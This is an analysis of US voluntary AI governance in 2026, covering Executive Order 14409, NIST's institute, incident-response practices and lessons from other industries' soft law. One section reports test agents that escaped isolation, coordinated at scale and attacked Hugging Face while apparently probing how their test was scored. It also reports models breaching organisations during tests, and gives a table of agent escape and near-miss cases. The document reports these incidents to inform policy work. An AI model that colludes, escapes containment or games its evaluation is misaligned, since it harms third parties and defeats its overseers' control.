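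The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the scheme "voluntary in form" and described it as the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before release. The latter description overlooks the institute's testing agreements, which had been in place throughout Trump's term. But the firm was right to look beyond the scheme's form. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, but does not give the legal basis. If developers believe the government can require such suspensions, they may agree to early testing partly to avoid harsher action.

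### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that White House staff went over the final version with invited companies on 4 August. It cited three people familiar with the discussions who said the administration did not plan to publish the framework. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, according to a source in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

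The benchmark is secret for good reasons. Published test questions could end up in a model's training data, and detailed results could help attackers choose a model. The reasons for keeping the framework secret are weaker, because it is supposed to explain how the government will protect a developer's secrets and who can become a trusted partner. Trump's order does not classify the framework, but the White House official said the government need not publish everything that is unclassified.

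The secrecy makes the scheme harder to use. The threshold is also classified, so a small developer may not know whether its model counts until it asks. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, nevertheless describes a benchmark "against which industry may assess their models". In June, Victoria Espinel, head of the software trade group BSA, praised the order for starting a "structured and transparent process".

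NIST's guidance has many of the weaknesses of any voluntary scheme, but anyone can read it. Start-ups can follow it without an invitation, state legislatures can refer to it, and lawyers can show it to a judge, none of which is possible with the White House framework.

### Limits on the institute's publications

A week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause public reports on its model evaluations while agencies carried out the order. The newspaper cited unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The executive order does not mention the institute or limit what it can publish, so any such instruction would have been separate from the order.

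On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about the report. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role in testing but asked them to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that public findings help other researchers, and that the institute's reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He was the only senator to sign the letter. It shows that the report worried a member of the president's party, but it does not confirm the report, because Budd's source was the Journal's article.

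Budd's example is strong. The institute has to protect the secrets of developers that give it unreleased models, but that does not justify withholding its findings about a Chinese model that anyone can download.

In May, NIST took down its announcement of the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, CIO Dive reported. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also lost two directors in about three months. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started in April, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, stepped down in July. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed Fall's departure and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

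### Break-ins by agents during tests

Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI found a week later that they were probably its own agents, whose hacking skills it had been testing, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

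Executive Order 14409 was a poor fit for this problem because it lets the government examine a model shortly before release, while these agents caused damage during the developers' own tests. A developer could comply fully with the framework and still lose control of an agent months before it had a model ready to release.

### What NIST's guidance covered at the time

In July 2026, NIST had no finished guidance for a developer whose agents attack someone else during a test. Its general guide to cybersecurity incidents, SP 800-61, was more useful to Hugging Face, as the victim of a break-in, than to OpenAI. At NIST's workshop that May, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, said that AI could play several roles in an incident, and that the working definition NIST shared with CISA fitted cases where AI was the victim or target. CISA had run an exercise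 with more than 50 experts that similarly concentrated, according to SecurityWeek, on threats to AI systems and to the information and other systems that depend on them.

Some of NIST's broader advice did apply. The AI RMF recommends that someone be able and required to switch off a misbehaving system, and OpenAI's agents were clearly misbehaving. But the framework does not explain how a company should notice that hundreds of agents are cooperating, whom it should warn, or when it can safely restart the test. The GenAI Profile leaves out most loss-of-control risks, and the misuse-risk guidelines, still a draft, deal with people who use models to cause harm.

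NIST was already working on both agents and incidents. Its agent standards initiative had issued a concept paper on identifying agents and controlling their access, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. In July 2025, the White House had asked NIST to work on AI incident response. Nearly ten months later, Raunak and Cihon (2026) opened the discussion at the May workshop with their slides, *AI Incident Management: Sketching the Problem Space*. The draft that treats agents as possible insider threats came out two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

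Earlier guidance could have helped more with the response to the break-ins than with preventing them, since a company can misconfigure a test whatever NIST recommends. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A developer that had practised for such an event might have stopped the agents sooner and warned Hugging Face.

### The White House accord

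On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company is to have:

- internal controls on its models' capabilities and behaviour, including controls to stop them hacking into systems "in unintended ways"
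- an internal team that checks these controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board that receives the reports

The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message as "police yourselves".

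The promise of outside audits is more definite than NIST's guidance, which only recommends independent evaluation. But Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the auditors are to assess whether the systems work as their designers intended. A company that intended to monitor only one in ten of its agents, and did so, might therefore pass.

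The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This overlaps with the work of NIST's consortium, which includes universities and other organisations as well as developers. The accord allows for its commitments to become law "over time", so standards that six companies write for themselves could later influence what Congress requires of everyone.

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. He put it under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the defence department and the government's personnel office. None of the four came from the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST.

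### The ten voluntary practices

NIST, NSA and CISA published the more detailed response, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), on 16 October. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but may also be relevant to companies that use such agents. Its ten practices cover preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting.

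The most useful part may be the agencies' definition of an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the government's new term for AI. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

An article in the National Law Review explains that a cybersecurity incident, as legally defined, targets a computer system or its information, while in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem. The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not. Some invented cases show how the definitions relate to each other.

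| Event | Cybersecurity incident | SI control incident |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal steals a model's weights | Yes | No |
| Hidden instructions in an email make an agent forward private files | Yes | No, because an attacker directed the agent |
| An agent under test breaks into another company's servers without being told to | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a large payment that nobody authorised | Not necessarily | Yes |
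| An agent starts looking for a way out of a test, and staff stop it before it gets past any controls | Not necessarily | Probably a near-miss |

The agencies also count cases in which an agent exploits a weakness that a person introduced by mistake. A developer therefore can't dismiss an incident as a configuration error if its agent exploited that error. The term "significant" is less clear, and two developers could disagree about whether the same behaviour was serious enough to count.

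Reporting these incidents to the institute or the NSA is voluntary. The agencies ask developers to meet any legal reporting duties first, then share information about control incidents and near-misses, including why the agent acted as it did. This partly fills the gap in incident reporting that NIST had noted in the GenAI Profile, but near-misses are easy to hide because they have no victims. Because reporting is voluntary, the practices are unlikely to substitute for incident reports under California's law, which accepts only federal standards at least as strict as its own.

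The developer also decides how much risk to accept. The agencies recommend that developers assess the risks before a training run or test, and start only when their leaders are satisfied with the result. Leaders who want to beat a competitor may accept more risk than they otherwise would.

The agencies finished the practices 95 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, about a third of the time NIST had for its main documents under Biden's order. They could work quickly because they built on existing cybersecurity guidance and the institute's experience testing models. Members of a consortium task group on monitoring and containing agents gave feedback, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST does not appear to have released a public draft, so organisations outside the consortium, including potential victims, probably had less chance to object.

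Frances Green, the lawyer who wrote the National Law Review article and a member of NIST's consortium, expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, although the agencies state that the practices are not legal guidance. She also expects the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurers' questionnaires. That seems plausible because a definition is easier to copy into a contract than a general recommendation to manage risk.

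### Plans for further incident guidance

On 2 November, NIST published IR 8621, its report on the May workshop. The report includes a plan to update SP 800-61, possibly in two parts. According to MeriTalk, Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and Part B would cover harm from misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST has not committed to writing Part B, which would matter more than Part A for cases like OpenAI's.

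Workshop participants warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond. They also said that investigators need records of an AI system's prompts, outputs and tool use, but that these records may contain sensitive information that needs protection. NIST plans to set up a community of interest to discuss such problems and may revise its guidance on computer logs.

NIST set no deadlines for this work. The report also describes voluntary principles for agent incidents during training and testing as forthcoming, although the agencies had issued practices on that subject two weeks earlier. NIST probably wrote that passage before October.

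### The institute's new name and reported staff move

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in three years. ExecutiveGov reported that the change does not apply to laws, so Congress's instructions to NIST still refer to artificial intelligence.

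Who runs the institute may also be changing, which would matter more. On 12 October, CNA relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the institute. The Information cited unnamed officials, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had commented when CNA published the story.

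If the report is correct, the institute's advice could reach decision-makers faster. A White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been a problem. But developers and foreign governments trust NIST's measurements partly because the agency has no political stake in the results. They may be more sceptical of an evaluation from officials who answer to the president's advisers, especially if they cannot read it.

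### Draft guidance on uplift

The institute has continued to publish guidance, regardless of what happened to its evaluation reports. On 24 November, it asked for public comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the help a model gives people with a task (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The misuse-risk guidelines had recommended uplift studies nearly two years earlier.

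## Arguments about what voluntary guidance can achieve for frontier AI

Defenders of soft law argue that governments cannot legislate quickly enough to keep up with AI, so voluntary guidance is better than waiting for laws. Critics reply that companies follow guidance only when it costs them little. Other industries provide evidence for both sides. Carmakers kept a voluntary promise to put automatic brakes in nearly all new American cars, but chemical companies that joined a voluntary environmental programme did not cut pollution faster than those that stayed out. Researchers scored 16 AI companies on their promises to the White House, and the average score was 53%.

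### Speed, expertise and flexibility

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University and a prominent defender of soft law for AI, calls it a "second-best approach" in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. He says it will fill most of the gap until governments pass laws.

That gap can last for years. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to issue 22 rules. By 2022 the agency had issued six, all late, according to *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line. NIST needed no new statute to write its AI guidance and published the main documents in nine months. But guidance can also take longer than legislation. NIST's misuse-risk guidelines were still a draft more than two years after their deadline, and in the meantime California, New York and Illinois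 passed laws on the largest developers.

Soft law can also draw on the people who know the technology best. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's study of the chemical industry, explains that companies can use a shared code to spread methods that have worked for some of them. But the same companies can also influence what the code leaves out. A developer that expects a test to expose a weakness in its model has a reason to argue for a different test, and outsiders may not know enough to object. NIST could overrule the developer, but the developer could then ignore the resulting guidance.

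Soft law is also easy to change. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the policy site OECD.AI, calls this flexibility soft law's main advantage for a technology that develops as fast as AI. NIST officials defended their 2024 guidance on similar grounds.

Voluntary guidance is easy to improve but also easy to weaken, whereas a legislature has to vote in public to weaken a law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assesses AI developers' voluntary commitments against six conditions for legitimate authority and rates them as "failing" on four, partly because companies can revise the commitments on their own. When one company lowers its standards, its competitors have a commercial reason to do the same. NIST's guidance has a similar weakness, since the second draft on misuse risk dropped the first draft's thresholds.

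### Shared vocabulary and later laws

Common terms and methods help companies and governments work together. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that international technical standards can align AI governance across countries and industries. For instance, a hospital in one country and a software supplier in another can write a contract more easily if they agree on what red-teaming means.

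Critics can answer that a shared vocabulary does not give companies a common limit to meet. A company told to decide how much risk it will tolerate can comply with almost any written answer, because the instruction has no pass mark. Defenders would say that the vocabulary has to come first, since nobody can set a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks until testers agree on what counts as a jailbreak.

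Guidance can also make it easier to pass laws, because legislators can refer to an existing text instead of writing their own. This is called incorporation by reference, and Texas has done something similar with the GenAI Profile. But companies sometimes adopt voluntary rules to avoid government interference. *Soft law 2.0* gives the example of video game publishers, who created a rating system for this reason. Some AI executives have called for more regulation, including Google's Sundar Pichai and Microsoft's Brad Smith, according to Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*. Still, a company that follows guidance to avoid a law will lose that incentive if it stops expecting one. Trump's campaign against state AI laws may therefore have weakened NIST's voluntary guidance as well.

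### Competition between developers

Suppose a developer needs six weeks to test whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a competitor plans to release a similar model in four weeks. The developer would lose customers by waiting. If it skipped the tests and something went wrong, most of the harm would fall on others, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

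Economists expect that voluntary programmes can run into three problems. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls them free riding, adverse selection and moral hazard. A free rider lets other companies pay to improve the industry's reputation. Adverse selection occurs when careless companies join a programme to look respectable. Moral hazard occurs when a member does less than it promised because nobody can tell.

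King and Lenox also describe the opposing view that companies can control each other without formal penalties. Executives may be embarrassed to have the worst record among their peers, new habits may spread through the industry, and companies may learn cheaper ways to behave well. This could work among AI developers, whose staff read each other's research and safety frameworks. But developers would need to see who is falling behind, and much of their testing is secret.

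Frontier developers also face less pressure from customers than most companies do. A bank choosing among 20 suppliers of ordinary software can reject any that ignore the AI RMF. It has fewer alternatives if it wants one of the most capable models, and it may care more about the model's abilities than about the developer's test plan.

On the other hand, companies in a small industry may find it easier to cooperate. King and Lenox discuss the economist Mancur Olson's theory that one or two members of a small group may care enough about a shared benefit to contribute more than their share toward it. A leading AI developer that expected a competitor's disaster to bring strict regulation on everyone might therefore help raise standards, even if others did little.

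### The survey of soft law programmes

Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a colleague at Arizona State, identified 634 AI soft law programmes published between 2001 and 2019. They classified the programmes by up to 107 variables and themes, including who created them and what subjects they covered. Their Brookings article, *How soft law is used in AI governance*, reports that only about 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

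The standard for inclusion in that 30% was low. *Soft law 2.0* lists staff training, a budget and an internal committee as mechanisms, alongside verification by outsiders, so the share with an outside check was probably much smaller. The AI RMF was published three years after the survey's cut-off, but it would probably have counted as having a mechanism because it recommends training staff and making executives responsible for risk, even though it requires no outside check.

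In another way, the figure makes soft law look worse than it is. More than half of the programmes were recommendations or strategies, another quarter were statements of principles, and only 60 were standards. A national AI strategy may not ask companies to do anything, in which case it needs no enforcement. Some programmes may also have had mechanisms that they did not make public. The survey examined the texts but not whether companies followed them, so it cannot show that programmes with enforcement worked better.

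Marchant and Gutierrez concluded that creators of soft law should build in incentives from the start. One option is to make compliance a condition of something that companies or researchers need, such as insurance or a grant. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* gives the example of stem cell research, where the leading journals publish only scientists who show that they followed agreed standards. It's hard to think of a private body with as much power over a frontier AI developer as these journals have over stem cell scientists, although a large customer such as the federal government might come close.

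### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, three months before Biden signed the order, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Like NIST guidance, the commitments were voluntary, covered similar subjects and used general language. They named the AI RMF as an example of the shared standards that companies should help develop and adopt.

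Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point for an indicator if it had published good enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

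| Commitment | Average score | One way to earn a point |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Use watermarks or record where content came from |
| Public reporting | 64% | Describe what the model can do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Advance AI safety research |
| Sharing information | 53% | Join a forum for sharing it |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Use independent experts |
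| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Support training for students and workers |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 34% | Include AI systems in an existing reward programme |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | Limit access to staff who need it |

OpenAI had the highest overall score at 83%, and Apple the lowest at 13%. The detailed results give some support to the view that companies do what is cheap or good for business. All 16 companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to NIST's consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, which they did through testing agreements with NIST's institute. Every company described its models' capabilities, which also helps sell them, but only five earned the point for reporting safety evaluations.

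The largest developers did better than one would expect from a simple version of that argument. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, their high scores do not show that the commitments changed much.

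The scores measure disclosure as much as behaviour. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its weights. A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, so the company may still have acted. Some points were also too easy to earn. Companies that made no audio or images got full marks for labelling them, although the eight companies that did make such content averaged 84%.

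The two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of the scores, partly because it was unclear what some commitments required, such as a promise to "protect children". The study also reports two different averages for protecting model weights, 17% in its summary and 23% in its table. The whole difference comes from Palantir's score, which is 0% in the text and 100% in the table. Both averages are low, but some of the companies hardly develop models and so had few weights to protect.

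The study's biggest limitation is that it cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior, because it does not include companies that made no commitments or measure what the signatories were doing beforehand. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what counts as success, suit each company's role, and require regular public reports. NIST's GenAI Profile would need similar changes before anyone could score companies on it fairly.

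### The automatic braking pledge

In 2016, 20 carmakers pledged to install automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a driver fails to react, in at least 95% of their light vehicles for the US market. NHTSA arranged the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group. All 20 had met the target by the production year that ended in August 2023, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

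IIHS published each company's progress, which the magazine Consumer Reports helped to monitor, so anyone could see which companies were behind. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) reported that ten companies had already reached 95% but five were below half. Stellantis went from 43% in 2021 to more than 95% a year later, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). IIHS and Consumer Reports also included automatic braking in their car ratings, which gave carmakers a commercial reason to install it.

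The threat of regulation probably helped too, but it does not explain everything. Congress did not order NHTSA to set minimum standards for the technology until November 2021, more than a year after half of the companies had met the target.

Companies did what the pledge measured and sometimes little more. In 2023, General Motors had automatic brakes in 98% of the vehicles that counted towards the target, but in only 6% of its heavier ones, which the target did not yet cover. The performance requirement was also modest. A system could qualify by slowing a car by 10 miles per hour in either of two tests, one at 12 miles per hour and the other at 25. Carmakers reported their own figures, and some might have installed the brakes anyway as the technology became cheaper.

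A stricter legal requirement has been much harder to achieve. In 2024, NHTSA ordered carmakers to sell vehicles that can avoid hitting a car ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians in the dark. The deadline was September 2029, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The industry's trade group sued in January 2025, arguing that the rule was practically impossible to meet with available technology. NHTSA has since proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

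Defenders of soft law can point out that drivers got a useful safety feature years before any law required it. Critics can reply that companies agreed to the pledge because it was easy, then resisted as soon as the government asked for brakes that work at higher speeds.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

American chemical companies started Responsible Care in 1989, after a series of accidents had damaged the industry's reputation. The worst was at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where thousands of people died. The industry's trade association required all of its roughly 180 members to adopt the programme, which had ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

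Like the AI RMF, Responsible Care described what companies should do but not what results they should achieve. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. King and Lenox point out that a company could use less paper in its offices and thereby satisfy the instruction to keep reducing waste. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

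King and Lenox compared members' emissions, weighted by toxicity, with those of other chemical companies from 1990 to 1996. They found no evidence that members improved faster. In one analysis members improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once they controlled for lasting differences between companies or plants. Companies with worse emissions for their sector were more likely to be members, which fits adverse selection.

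The study did not measure accidents, and its models explained little of the variation in emissions. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their pollution more carefully. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, with both members and nonmembers improving.

In 2005, Responsible Care began to require certification by outside auditors. This should have made it harder for companies to join in name only, but later studies found little benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* found no significant effect on accidents at 1,460 facilities over a similar period. This may be because auditors checked how companies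 managed pollution and safety, not how much they polluted. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same limitation, since it covers how a company manages its AI systems rather than how safe those systems are.

The American nuclear industry had more success with self-regulation. After reviewing earlier research, King and Lenox attribute this partly to the small number of companies and weaker competition between them. The industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and twice showed it an assessment of a company. In one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely and no federal regulator has comparable powers over them.

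### Conditions for guidance to work

These cases suggest that guidance works best when it has a measurable target, someone who checks, and a cost for companies that ignore it.

| Programme | Measurable target | Outside check | Cost of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking pledge | 95% of vehicles | Published progress reports, based on companies' own figures | Bad publicity and weaker safety ratings |
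| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Each company chose its own | None required | Expulsion, which the association never used |
| White House commitments | Few clear targets | None in the original agreement | Possible bad publicity |
| GenAI Profile | Each company chooses its own | Recommended but not required | Little, though some state laws reward compliance |

The cases are few, and the braking pledge had all three advantages, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most. Evidence from Responsible Care suggests that checking alone is not enough.

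A measurable target is the hardest condition to meet for frontier AI. Testing whether a model helps terrorists is harder than testing whether a car brakes automatically, because nobody can safely run the full test. NIST could more easily set targets for procedures, such as publishing a safety report before every major release or preventing employees from copying a model's weights. Developers might then concentrate on those targets and neglect dangers that are harder to measure, much as General Motors left automatic emergency braking out of most of its heavier vehicles.

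Checking is easier to arrange because NIST's institute already tests models by agreement with developers, though it keeps the results confidential. It could publish a yearly list of developers that completed an agreed set of tests before release, without revealing the results.

A company's incentive to follow voluntary guidance depends partly on who is harmed when something goes wrong. Automatic brakes protect the people who buy the car, so carmakers can advertise them, but a chemical company's customers gain little if its plant pollutes less. Similarly, AI companies have more commercial reason to follow NIST's advice on false answers and data leaks, because customers harmed by these problems can complain or switch suppliers. They have less commercial reason to follow its advice on biological weapons, because most of the potential victims are not their customers.
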